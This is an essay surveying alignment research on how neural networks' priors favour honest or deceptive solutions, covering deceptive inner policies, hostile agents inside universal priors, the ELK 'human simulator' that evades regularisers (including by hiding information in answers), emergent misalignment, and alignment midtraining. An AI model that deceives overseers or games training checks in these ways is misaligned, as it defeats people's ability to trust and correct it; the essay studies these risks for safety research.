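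Whether the inner search returns a deceptive policy therefore depends on the disputed claims about simplicity. Developers might also be able to extend the time penalty to the inner policy. Training adjusts the whole system, so a penalty on total running time would put some pressure on the search to return fast policies. Hubinger left open which objectives would make a minimal circuit search only for minimal circuits.

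### Searching or hardcoding the answer

Rohin Shah objected to the assumption in step 1. The case for small circuits was that they leave out unnecessary computation. By the same reasoning, the smallest circuit should leave out the search and contain only its result. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write a program that does it, but if they could find one, running it would be faster than learning one each time. For a small number of tasks, a circuit could identify the task and then apply a policy stored for it.

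Hubinger replied that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays about the same size. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. His example was minimising an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. With enough different functions, a method that moves downhill should take up less room than a table of answers.

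The reply works better for circuits than for pure running time. A computer can look up one entry in a huge table without reading the rest, but a circuit has to include gates for every entry. Shah accepted that a table would lose with infinitely many inputs, but he still expected the best solution to be a collection of good heuristics that solve problems directly, without a general search for a policy. The reduction works only if search beats every alternative, and showing that search beats a lookup table doesn't show that it beats those heuristics.

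Experiments show that networks can learn general procedures, but they do not show that these procedures are always the simplest, fastest or smallest solution. For example, the regression experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cited in 2025 produced both a general solution and a memorising one. It did not identify the smallest circuit for the problems. The general solution also had no objective of its own and no reason to deceive anyone.

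### From circuits to trained networks

Developers fix the number of layers and units before training, so gradient descent chooses among models that all have the same nominal size and take the same time for each pass. With weight decay, training favours models with a low weight norm, which is different from favouring small or fast ones.

A ReLU unit with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, contributes 2 to the sum of squared weights. Ten units whose input and output weights are all about 0.316 together compute the same function and also contribute 2. Weight decay therefore penalises the one unit and the ten equally, while a circuit prior would strongly favour the single unit.

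Weight decay could still remove a separate check for whether the model is in training. The check returns the same result throughout training, so a constant term might replace it with smaller weights. But this would require a gradual path from the network with the check to the one with the constant, and a check that shares weights with useful computation could survive.

Hubinger acknowledged that his reduction does not directly apply to real machine learning systems. He later said he no longer thought a circuit prior might rule out deception. Belrose thought Hubinger was very likely wrong about minimal circuits, and that we can learn little about neural networks from either circuit priors or simplicity priors over programs.

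Abudy and colleagues' 2025 experiments come closer than most to selecting real networks by size, and in one of them a slightly wrong network was selected because its description was shorter. But those networks only predicted brackets and could not have represented their own training process, so they could not have been deceptive.

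## Replacing the network's default prior

Penalties on length, running time or size leave out most of what people already know about the world. Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that this omission is a safety problem as well as a waste of data. If a learner's prior is poor, a model that contains an agent with a better prior can beat a model that describes the world directly. He proposed giving the learner the better prior from the start.

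### A better prior inside a worse one

The argument starts from universal priors, which spread probability over every pattern a computer could generate. The classic example is the output of a randomly chosen program. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that

P(x) > c × Q(x)

for every data sequence x. The constant can depend on Q but not on x. In terms of bits, a learner using P never needs more than log₂(1/c) extra bits to encode the data. That cost is fixed, so with endless data it becomes negligible per example, and any two universal priors end up making nearly the same predictions.

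With finite data, the fixed penalty can be very large. If Q takes 10,000 bits to specify, c may be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A learner using P could then give the right answer a probability of only 1 in 1,000 on a thousand occasions when Q gave it a probability near 1, and the guarantee would still hold. The inequality doesn't limit when those mistakes happen or how much harm they do.

A universal prior can contain accurate beliefs about the world in two forms. A direct model is a program that describes the world, while an indirect model is a program that describes an agent, which reasons about the world and outputs its predictions. Christiano expects a capable agent to have a much better prior than "a random program". For example, the agent can reason that it exists and that its choices matter, which rules out the overwhelming majority of programs.

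Suppose the direct model takes 1,000 bits. Describing an agent takes 200 bits, and picking out the same world with the agent's better prior takes only 700 more. The indirect model then takes 900 bits, so it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the direct one. The indirect model is more probable whenever describing the agent takes fewer bits than its prior saves.

Both models fit the data, but the indirect model's behaviour on new inputs depends on how the agent generalises, and the agent may be deceptive. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice. However, a real network's prior is not universal. The argument applies to a real network only if the model class contains a suitable agent and gradient descent can reach it, and the inequality does not establish either condition.

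### Whether the agent is worth its cost

In an earlier, more exotic form of Christiano's argument, intelligent beings in a simple universe guess that a predictor may be simulating them. They choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit, and broadcast the data that world would produce. If the broadcast happens to match the predictor's data, the predictor treats their universe as a plausible explanation of its data, and they can later insert a false prediction that serves their ends.

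Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), reply that a simpler hypothesis leaves out the beings and has a model sample directly from the same distribution over worlds. Both hypotheses still have to specify which world came up and where in that world someone collected the data, so this adds the same complexity to each. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings would need to be undeterred by the resources the plan requires and by their inability to check whether it worked. And if the hypothesis with the beings really were simpler, people should believe it about their own experience.

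The disagreement is about whether it takes fewer bits to define "important and exploitable worlds" directly or to describe beings whose reasoning would pick them out. If the direct definition took 300 bits and describing the beings took 250, the indirect hypothesis would be 50 bits shorter. Cohen and Hutter judge the direct definition to be much simpler, but they do not calculate either length.

They give a different reply for an agent that forms inside a predictor because it helps with prediction. During training, the agent's choices have affected only the computation around it. A model in which its choices affect only that computation explains everything the agent has observed, and is simpler than one that links those choices to the outside world. An agent with the simpler model would have no reason to plan for effects in the outside world.

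Cohen and Hutter argue that a deceptive agent inside a network that imitates people contributes only one thing in training, which is to approve the imitation every time. A constant "yes" could replace it, much as the smallest circuit would drop a separate check for whether it is in training. They do not consider this argument conclusive, especially for networks in which the agent and the imitator share weights.

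These replies cover only learners that imitate people. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that plan over the long term, including those trained by reinforcement learning, far more dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents penalized for straying from a purely predictive base policy. Imitation is also limited, because a perfect imitator repeats people's mistakes.

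### Asking people for the prior

Christiano proposed his remedy in *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose D is a large set of examples with known answers, such as past forecasts, and D\* is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and then apply it to D\*, so the network's inductive bias determines how it generalizes from one to the other. A person who had learned everything in D might generalize more sensibly, but D may contain billions of examples, too many for a person to learn.

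*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) uses the example of classifying dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D\* stand on grass. The rules "huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like" and "photographs with white pixels at the bottom show huskies" fit D equally well. Almost any person would prefer the first rule, but a network's prior may not favour it.

The scheme puts what D teaches into a background model Z, which in the simplest version is a few pages of text.

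1. People judge how plausible different versions of Z are. They also judge how likely an answer y is for an input x, assuming that Z is true. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
2. Developers search for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z), where the sum runs over the examples in D. As Z changes, they collect new judgements and retrain the networks.
3. People answer a random sample of the questions in D\* with the best Z in front of them.
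4. A final network learns from those answers and handles the rest of D\*.

The formula in step 2 is the MAP rule with people's prior in place of the network's. Adding up the examples separately is valid if Z contains everything relevant that D teaches, so that a person who accepts Z would make the same prediction for each example whether or not they had seen the others. People then need to consider only one example at a time.

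Suppose people give the fluffy-dog rule a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and the snow rule 2⁻⁴⁰. Since both fit D equally well, the fluffy-dog rule is about a billion times as probable. But as with any prior, a large enough data set would outweigh this preference if the snow rule fitted even slightly better.

The search may be much harder than training a network, because text has no gradient to follow. Christiano suggests having people propose versions of Z and training a model to imitate them. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, so Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. People would judge whether the notes make sense given the weights. They could reject a supposed husky detector, for instance, if a snow detector could trigger it without any sign of ears or fur.

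Matching a network that knows more than any person requires a larger Z. Christiano imagines Z as a library too big for anyone to read. Two AI systems debate what it implies about a question and cite short passages to a human judge. Barnes describes the idea as more a research proposal than an algorithm. In later comments, Christiano expected Z to be roughly as large as the network's weights and to look a lot like them, and he wondered whether the scheme was in some sense only a reframing of the original problem.

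*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a system with a similar structure, but its purpose is to model how people learn concepts from a few examples. A language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary language, and the system reweights them by a likelihood and by a prior estimated from human data. It can predict people's judgements on problems about numbers and sets. This is evidence that a prior taken from people can work when the hypotheses are short and readable, which is the easy case for Christiano's scheme. The language model's own bias still determines which hypotheses are available to reweight.

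### What the network still decides

In Christiano's scheme, people apply what they learn from D to D\*. The final network only has to answer questions drawn from the same source as its training sample. Neural networks usually do this well, but the final network's inductive bias still affects individual answers.

One commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, raised the more dangerous possibility of rare catastrophic answers. Suppose the network trains on N answers and then handles 10N more questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer to each question at random with probability 1/(10N), it has about a 90% chance of giving none in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees good behaviour only on average, and that developers would need another method for rare failures, such as adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make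 the network fail. He replied that without the scheme, developers would not even know which answers counted as failures.

The networks that learn people's judgements about Z also begin with the default prior. Another commenter asked how anyone could derive a safe prior from one that might already favour a hostile agent, since the agent could give normal judgements until it had a chance to corrupt Z. Random sampling does not remove this risk.

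### Two heads and 10,000 saved bits

In 2021 Christiano tried to change the prior without writing anything as text. He considered a model that watches video and answers questions about what will happen next, with people supplying the training answers. An honest model translates its internal information into language, while a different model predicts what the people would answer. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the people can't tell, only the honest model reports it.

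Both models include the same world model, which takes N bits (a trillion in Christiano's example). The honest translator takes another 10,000 bits and the predictor of human answers only 1,000, so a simplicity prior favours the predictor by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. The predictor is short because the world model already describes people who speak the language, and the predictor only has to pick out what they would say. The honest model in effect specifies the language twice, once in the translator and again in its description of people.

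Christiano's idea was to specify the language first and then use it to shorten the description of people. The network has two heads, or output stages, that share one world model. One head is honest and the other predicts human answers. An imaginary random process fills in the network in two stages:

1. It draws both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
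2. It draws the other half of the world model again and again until the two heads agree on the whole training set.

Discarding the draws that fail saves bits. If one draw in 1,024 makes the heads agree, then each successful draw becomes 1,024 times as probable once the others are gone, which is a saving of 10 bits. When a fraction p of the draws succeed,

total bits = stage 1 + stage 2 − log₂(1/p)

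Most random second halves describe people who misuse the language, so the head that predicts human answers disagrees with the honest one. Christiano assumes that a random description of people is no more likely to get the language right than a random translator. Then p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the saving is 10,000 bits. The total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits, compared with N + 10,000 for the honest model alone. The saved bits are the part of the description of people that covers how they use language, which the honest head has already supplied.

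The new total only equals the number of bits needed to predict human answers, so this step removes a disadvantage without creating a preference for honesty. The saving can't be much larger, because the second half could always force agreement by building a copy of the honest translator into the world model. That would take about 10,000 bits, so p cannot be much smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But p could easily be larger, which would reduce the saving. If one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ random descriptions of people used language correctly, the saving would be 4,000 bits, and the two-headed model would still need 6,000 more bits than predicting human answers.

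A plain simplicity prior could in principle lead to the same shortcut, but the model would then have to search for a suitable second half every time it ran, which would make it extremely slow. Christiano's scheme does that search during training instead.

### Adding a preference for honesty

Christiano's second step uses a simple process, in which a person answers the question, and a complex one, in which investigators also use extra recordings, other people's answers and help from AI systems. The two heads must agree on a small data set that contains only questions the simple process gets right. The first head, which gives the model's answers, must fit a larger data set that adds questions where the complex process corrected the simple one.

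Suppose predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex one takes 2,000, and being honest takes 10,000. The table gives the number of bits needed for each pair of heads.

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | predicts simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| honest | predicts complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
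| predicts complex | honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| predicts complex | predicts complex | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| honest | honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| predicts complex | predicts simple | at least 2,000 | under 1,000, by assumption | over N + 1,000 |
| predicts simple | any | | | does not fit the larger data set |

The pair that fits the data using the fewest resources has an honest first head. Christiano acknowledges that this result needs several strong assumptions, including that the complex process is harder to predict than the simple one. He hopes this will hold if the investigators' AI assistants are as large as the model, because a model can't easily simulate others of its own size. He worries most that predicting the simple process efficiently may require equally complicated methods.

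The data must also be free of mistakes that the model could have predicted. If each such mistake worsened the honest head's fit by 10 bits, 100 of them would cancel a 1,000-bit advantage. Christiano proposes training only on comparisons where people are confident that one of two answers is better.

### How rival models exploit the agreement condition

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, worked through the first step and found many ways it could fail. For example, the bit count adds no penalty for the division between the two stages, but a real prior might penalize putting particular parts of the model in particular stages. Hubinger thinks an architecture whose two parts could grow at a fixed penalty per bit might solve this.

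A more general difficulty is that every model can use the agreement condition, including dishonest ones. A model that predicts human answers could leave its whole world model to the second stage and arrange its heads to agree only if that world model is logically consistent. Few random world models are consistent, so this saves many bits. An honest model could impose this condition in addition to its own, but the savings may overlap. Suppose consistency saves 6,000 bits, correct language saves 10,000, and the two together save only 13,000. If both models use the consistency condition, correct language saves the honest model only 7,000 more bits, which is less than the 10,000 the honest translator needs.

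Hubinger considered another version of this problem essentially fatal to the original proposal. Because the heads must agree on the training set, a dishonest model can make agreement depend on predicting one part of each training input from the rest. That condition could determine most of the world model, probably including how people use language, and leave the honest head with almost nothing to save.

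He then tried requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer contained information about the training set. But people don't understand every possible input, so the model needs a test for which questions a person should be able to answer, and the heads have to agree only on those. The second stage can then describe people who understand nothing, in which case no question passes the test, the heads never have to agree, and the saving disappears. Hubinger called this problem "rocks for brains" and thought it essentially fatal to the revised version.

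The second stage can also describe people who avoid complicated events. No training question is about someone a million years old, so the model can describe people as never choosing to live that long, which removes the need to compute what they would do at that age.

Hubinger proposed partial fixes for some of these problems. To stop the model from describing people who understand nothing, he suggested a test that picks out basic facts about the world without using a model of people. Some of his revised priors would be very hard to implement in a neural network.

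In the discussion, a commenter doubted that the scheme would help. If the second stage supplies the heads, making them match means drawing the same function twice, so a function with probability P gets a weight proportional to P². The 9,000-bit disadvantage of honesty would double to 18,000 bits. Hubinger agreed about that case but replied that the intended model fixes both heads in the first stage and leaves only the description of people to the second. The commenter still did not see why the intended arrangement should win and left the question open.

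### The ELK prize proposals

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, posed a more general form of the same problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and offered prizes for solutions. In its example, one network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. An honest reporter translates that state into language. A "human simulator" instead gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe even when a thief has hacked the camera.

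Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Many were regularisers, penalties or rewards intended to steer training towards the honest reporter. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample the centre had already published. The centre then described a new way for each of these families of proposals to fail.

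| Regulariser | How a human simulator could get around it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Use the state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that help another model predict people | Scramble the simulation so that no other model can reuse it |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | Hide information in answers that people can't check |
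| Penalise large changes in the answer after small changes in the state | Benefit from a predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
| Penalise reading many parts of the state | Read the few parts that are enough to tell what a person would believe |
| Compress the state before the reporter sees it | Build the human simulation into the compression |
| Change the state to alter one answer, then check that the other answers are plausible | Detect the change and simulate what a person would say in the altered situation |
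| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Take over when a predictor starts to use a new way of representing the world |

Most of these counterexamples rely on the human simulator being much simpler and faster than the honest reporter. With the figures from Christiano's two-headed example, the simulator is 9,000 bits simpler, so it could include any trick that takes fewer than 9,000 bits and still be simpler than the reporter.

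The series of reporters relies on a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each later update is small. The centre objects that a predictor can change smoothly and still force a large change in the reporter. For instance, the predictor might begin to average its usual forecast with one from a completely different method, giving the new method very little weight at first. An honest reporter would immediately need a whole second translator for the new method. If simulating people is simpler than translating, training would add a simulator for the new method instead, and the reporter would become part translator and part simulator.

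The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works even under pessimistic assumptions, so one plausible story of failure was enough for it to reject a proposal. Its rejection of the regularisers therefore does not show that they would fail in an actual network. For example, the centre was not sure that the counterexample to compression was computationally feasible. In practice, it expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

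## Pretraining as the prior for later training

Developers of language models already replace the architecture's default prior with one that nobody wrote down. They pretrain a network to predict huge amounts of text and then fine-tune it on far fewer examples or rewards. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it tends to find behaviours that are easy to reach from those weights.

What later training can easily reach depends on what the model already contains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of pointing someone to the text of Hamlet. A reader who has memorised the play needs only the title, while other readers need a link or the full text. Similarly, a model that can already predict how a careless doctor talks should need only a small change to talk that way.

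### The starting weights as a penalty

The simplest formal version adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for moving away from the starting weights w₀:

loss(w) + α × |w − w₀|²

Minimising this sum gives the MAP weights under a Gaussian prior centred on w₀, whereas ordinary weight decay centres the prior on zero. In a linear model, gradient descent has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. When the unit that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on (1,2)→5, it ends at the weights closest to its starting point that fit the example. Fine-tuning therefore moves pretrained weights of (3,0) to (3.4, 0.8), and pretrained weights of (0,2) to (0.2, 2.4). Both fine-tuned units fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (1,0) the first outputs 3.4 and the second 0.2.

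Reinforcement learning on language models often penalises changes in the outputs instead of the weights. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the initial model gives the reply y, and r(y) the reward for that reply. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the initial model as the prior. Suppose the initial model is three times as likely to give an honest reply as a flattering one. If both receive the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one. If the flattering reply receives one point more and β is 0.5, its probability relative to the honest reply rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, making it about 2.5 times as likely.

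In networks with several layers, the penalty also depends on how pretraining arranged the weights. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derived the exact penalty for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input feature by a coefficient built from the weights of two layers. Among the functions that fit the new data, fine-tuning selects the one with the lowest total penalty. A feature's coefficient usually adds less to the penalty if it was already large after pretraining.

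Suppose two features always have equal values in the fine-tuning data, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. Suppose also that pretraining started from small weights (a scale of 0.01, balanced between the layers) and gave the first feature a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0. The formula then gives the first feature 98% of the sum if the output weights restart at zero, but only 50.5% if they restart at 10, so pretraining hardly matters in the second case.

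Anguita and colleagues also show that the relative size of the two layers' initial weights can change the fine-tuning penalty without changing what pretraining learns. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute the same function and still favour different functions in fine-tuning. The relative size of the initial weights also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

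The analogy with a Bayesian prior has limits. The KL formula describes a prior over replies to the training prompts and doesn't determine how the model will answer other prompts. The starting weights are a single point, not a distribution, and unless the loss includes a penalty, their influence can depend on how long training lasts. Unlike Bayesian updating, training can also be path-dependent, because a network may forget early data.

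Pretraining itself still needs a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a learner treats every possible sequence of problems as equally likely, it learns nothing about the next problem from solving any number of earlier ones. The bias of the untrained architecture therefore still affects what a network learns from its pretraining text.

### Copying a chosen prior into a network

Researchers can test the analogy more directly by choosing a prior and trying to build it into the starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths did this for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023 preprint; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). Their prior favoured languages that can be defined briefly using operations such as "one or more copies of".

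They drew languages from this prior and used them to prepare an LSTM:

1. They copied the network and trained the copy on strings from one language.
2. They tested the copy on new strings from that language.
3. They adjusted the original network's weights so that a future copy would learn the language better.

After many rounds, they tested the network on 56 languages that it had not seen. It learned from few examples almost as well as an explicitly Bayesian program, while a standard LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as that program. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most 2.5 minutes. The prepared network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English, which was impractical for the Bayesian program. It handled recursion better than a standard network.

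*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this procedure gives the network a good starting point but no prior. The network still minimises ordinary cross-entropy when it learns a new language, and under that objective a trained LSTM slightly outscored Lan and colleagues' correct one. At the training set sizes that Well and colleagues examined, McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, training loss kept falling but test loss rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

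They also trained the network on 1,000 strings made of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 16. It got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where strings should end only up to n = 38, or n = 45 when trained on 100,000 strings. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works for any n.

Early stopping favours functions close to the starting weights, so one could treat it as part of the prior. Well and colleagues reply that the theorem supporting this view covers linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and that training for a fixed number of passes doesn't balance fit against distance from the starting weights. The speed of learning that McCoy and Griffiths reported is still useful, but it depended on stopping early and was lost with longer training, whereas the effect of a Bayesian prior would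 have remained.

Prior-fitted networks avoid this problem by keeping the same weights for every new task. Developers draw many functions from a chosen prior, generate a small data set from each, and train one network to read the data set and predict a missing label. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts each label's Bayesian posterior probability. For example, suppose the functions are two-weight threshold units drawn from the equal-variance prior. Given (1,0)→1, the network would minimise its loss by assigning output 1 on (1,1) its posterior probability of 3/4.

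Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this idea to a much broader prior. They trained networks on sequences generated by universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. They aimed to approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with a universal prior, and concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

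In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), transformers were often the best of the tested designs on sequences no longer than those in training, but often the worst on longer ones. The paper suggests that their position encoding may explain this, because positions beyond 256 never appeared in training. A network can therefore follow the chosen prior on the kind of data sets it trained on and depart from it elsewhere.

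### Pretrained models with the same loss

Nobody chooses the prior of an ordinary language model so precisely, and we can learn little about that prior from the model's pretraining loss. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 copies of a small six-layer transformer with different random seeds. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never included a city's coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

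The copies' final pretraining losses were within a 5% band. The median copy scored 0.89 on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalised best. Copies that generalised better also tended to change their weights less during fine-tuning (correlation −0.40), as one would expect if the right solution was closer to their starting point.

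To test the cause, Yang and Park tried to improve two poor copies by making them resemble one of the best. Training them to imitate its next-token predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.06 to 0.03 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other. This was not enough to make them generalise like the better copy, as their accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning was still about 0.07. Training them to match its internal activations, and continuing to do so throughout fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27.

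The same method raised one score from 0.256 to 0.403 in the language model Pythia-160M and usually helped in a 410-million-parameter version. It worked only with activations from the later layers.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found related evidence in 11 larger models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It measured how well a linear formula could recover the answers to factual relations from a model's activations before fine-tuning. New relations derived from those with more easily recovered answers generalised better after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. This result is correlational, whereas Yang and Park's came from an intervention.

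### General and narrow misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows that a pretrained prior can favour the broader of two behaviours when both fit the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to be harmful in general, and models often learn the general behaviour.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced general misalignment. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a KL penalty that kept its answers on other subjects close to the initial model's. The general solution reached a lower training loss for the same parameter norm, and its loss rose less when they perturbed the weights. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

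These measurements fit the penalty account. In medical training data, "harmful" and "harmful about medicine" always occur together, like the two equal features in the diagonal network. If pretraining gave the model a strong representation of harmful characters in general, fine-tuning can use it with a small change, while limiting the harm to medicine requires a further change. The model could represent and learn the narrow solution, so the architecture did not exclude it, but the solution lasted only as long as the objective penalised the general one.

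Researchers still disagree about how general the favoured solution is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They gave the models 822 prompts and had another model score how harmful the replies were. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the training data in the initial model's activations. The farther a prompt was from the centre, the less harmful the reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. They grouped prompts into bins and reported the best layer for each model, both of which probably make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

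The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% even though the content stayed the same. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets share nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In one of the models that Li, Dai and colleagues tested, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The "general" solution may therefore apply mainly to conversations that resemble requests for advice.

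### Text about how AI systems behave

If pretraining sets the prior, developers could change it by changing the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems chose either aligned or misaligned actions in high-stakes situations. For another, they removed most text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

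| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the stronger result, because the researchers had written no documents for those questions. The effect also persisted after later training. All the models received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then trained on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points.

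Other results fit the Bayesian picture less well. After the same later training, the model pretrained on more text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, although it had started out more misaligned. Timing also mattered. Adding 500 million tokens of aligned examples in the last 1% of training gave a final misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the researchers spread about ten times as many through the whole of training. Aligned pretraining also did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The researchers trained only one model for each condition and did not test later reinforcement learning.

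The multiple-choice questions cannot distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one that picks the answer its developers want. Many of the added documents could have the same limitation, because a story in which an AI behaves well fits both a sincere character and one waiting for a better opportunity. Stories in which the AI spends many years passing up safe opportunities to defect would favour the sincere character, but they would also fit a sufficiently patient schemer.

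In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a prior holds up when later data conflict with it. Midtraining continues pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning begins. In their invented task, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

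When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. Both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so midtraining determined which motive each model followed. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46% in the second.

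A Bayesian learner could react just as sharply. If each conflicting example favoured profit by only one bit, 164 of them would outweigh a prior of 10⁴⁹ to 1 for the charter. So a pretrained prior can determine what a model learns where the fine-tuning data are ambiguous, but developers shouldn't expect it to prevail against data that consistently favour the opposite behaviour. The change could also be hard to notice, because the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even though it now mostly chose profit.

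Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples showed five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the midtraining documents that demonstrated those two clauses with general descriptions.

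The effect of midtraining also depended on the method of later training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining increased charter choices by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Most conditions used a single seed, and companies may have better methods than the public ones tested here.

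Results from AI companies also differ, according to a summary by Baines and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefits of training on documents about a model's constitution can persist through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that midtraining effects tend to disappear when later training teaches the model to reason.

### Errors in the feedback

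The 164 conflicting examples resemble the mistakes that human raters and automatic graders commonly make in fine-tuning. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, consider whether a pretrained model might correct such mistakes. If the model already represents the intended behaviour, that behaviour alone may be a simpler explanation of the feedback than the same behaviour plus a list of errors. They cite earlier experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels made fewer mistakes than the weaker model. They expect the pretrained model to correct scattered errors but not systematic ones, such as a preference for flattery among raters, because a simple rule can predict systematic errors too.

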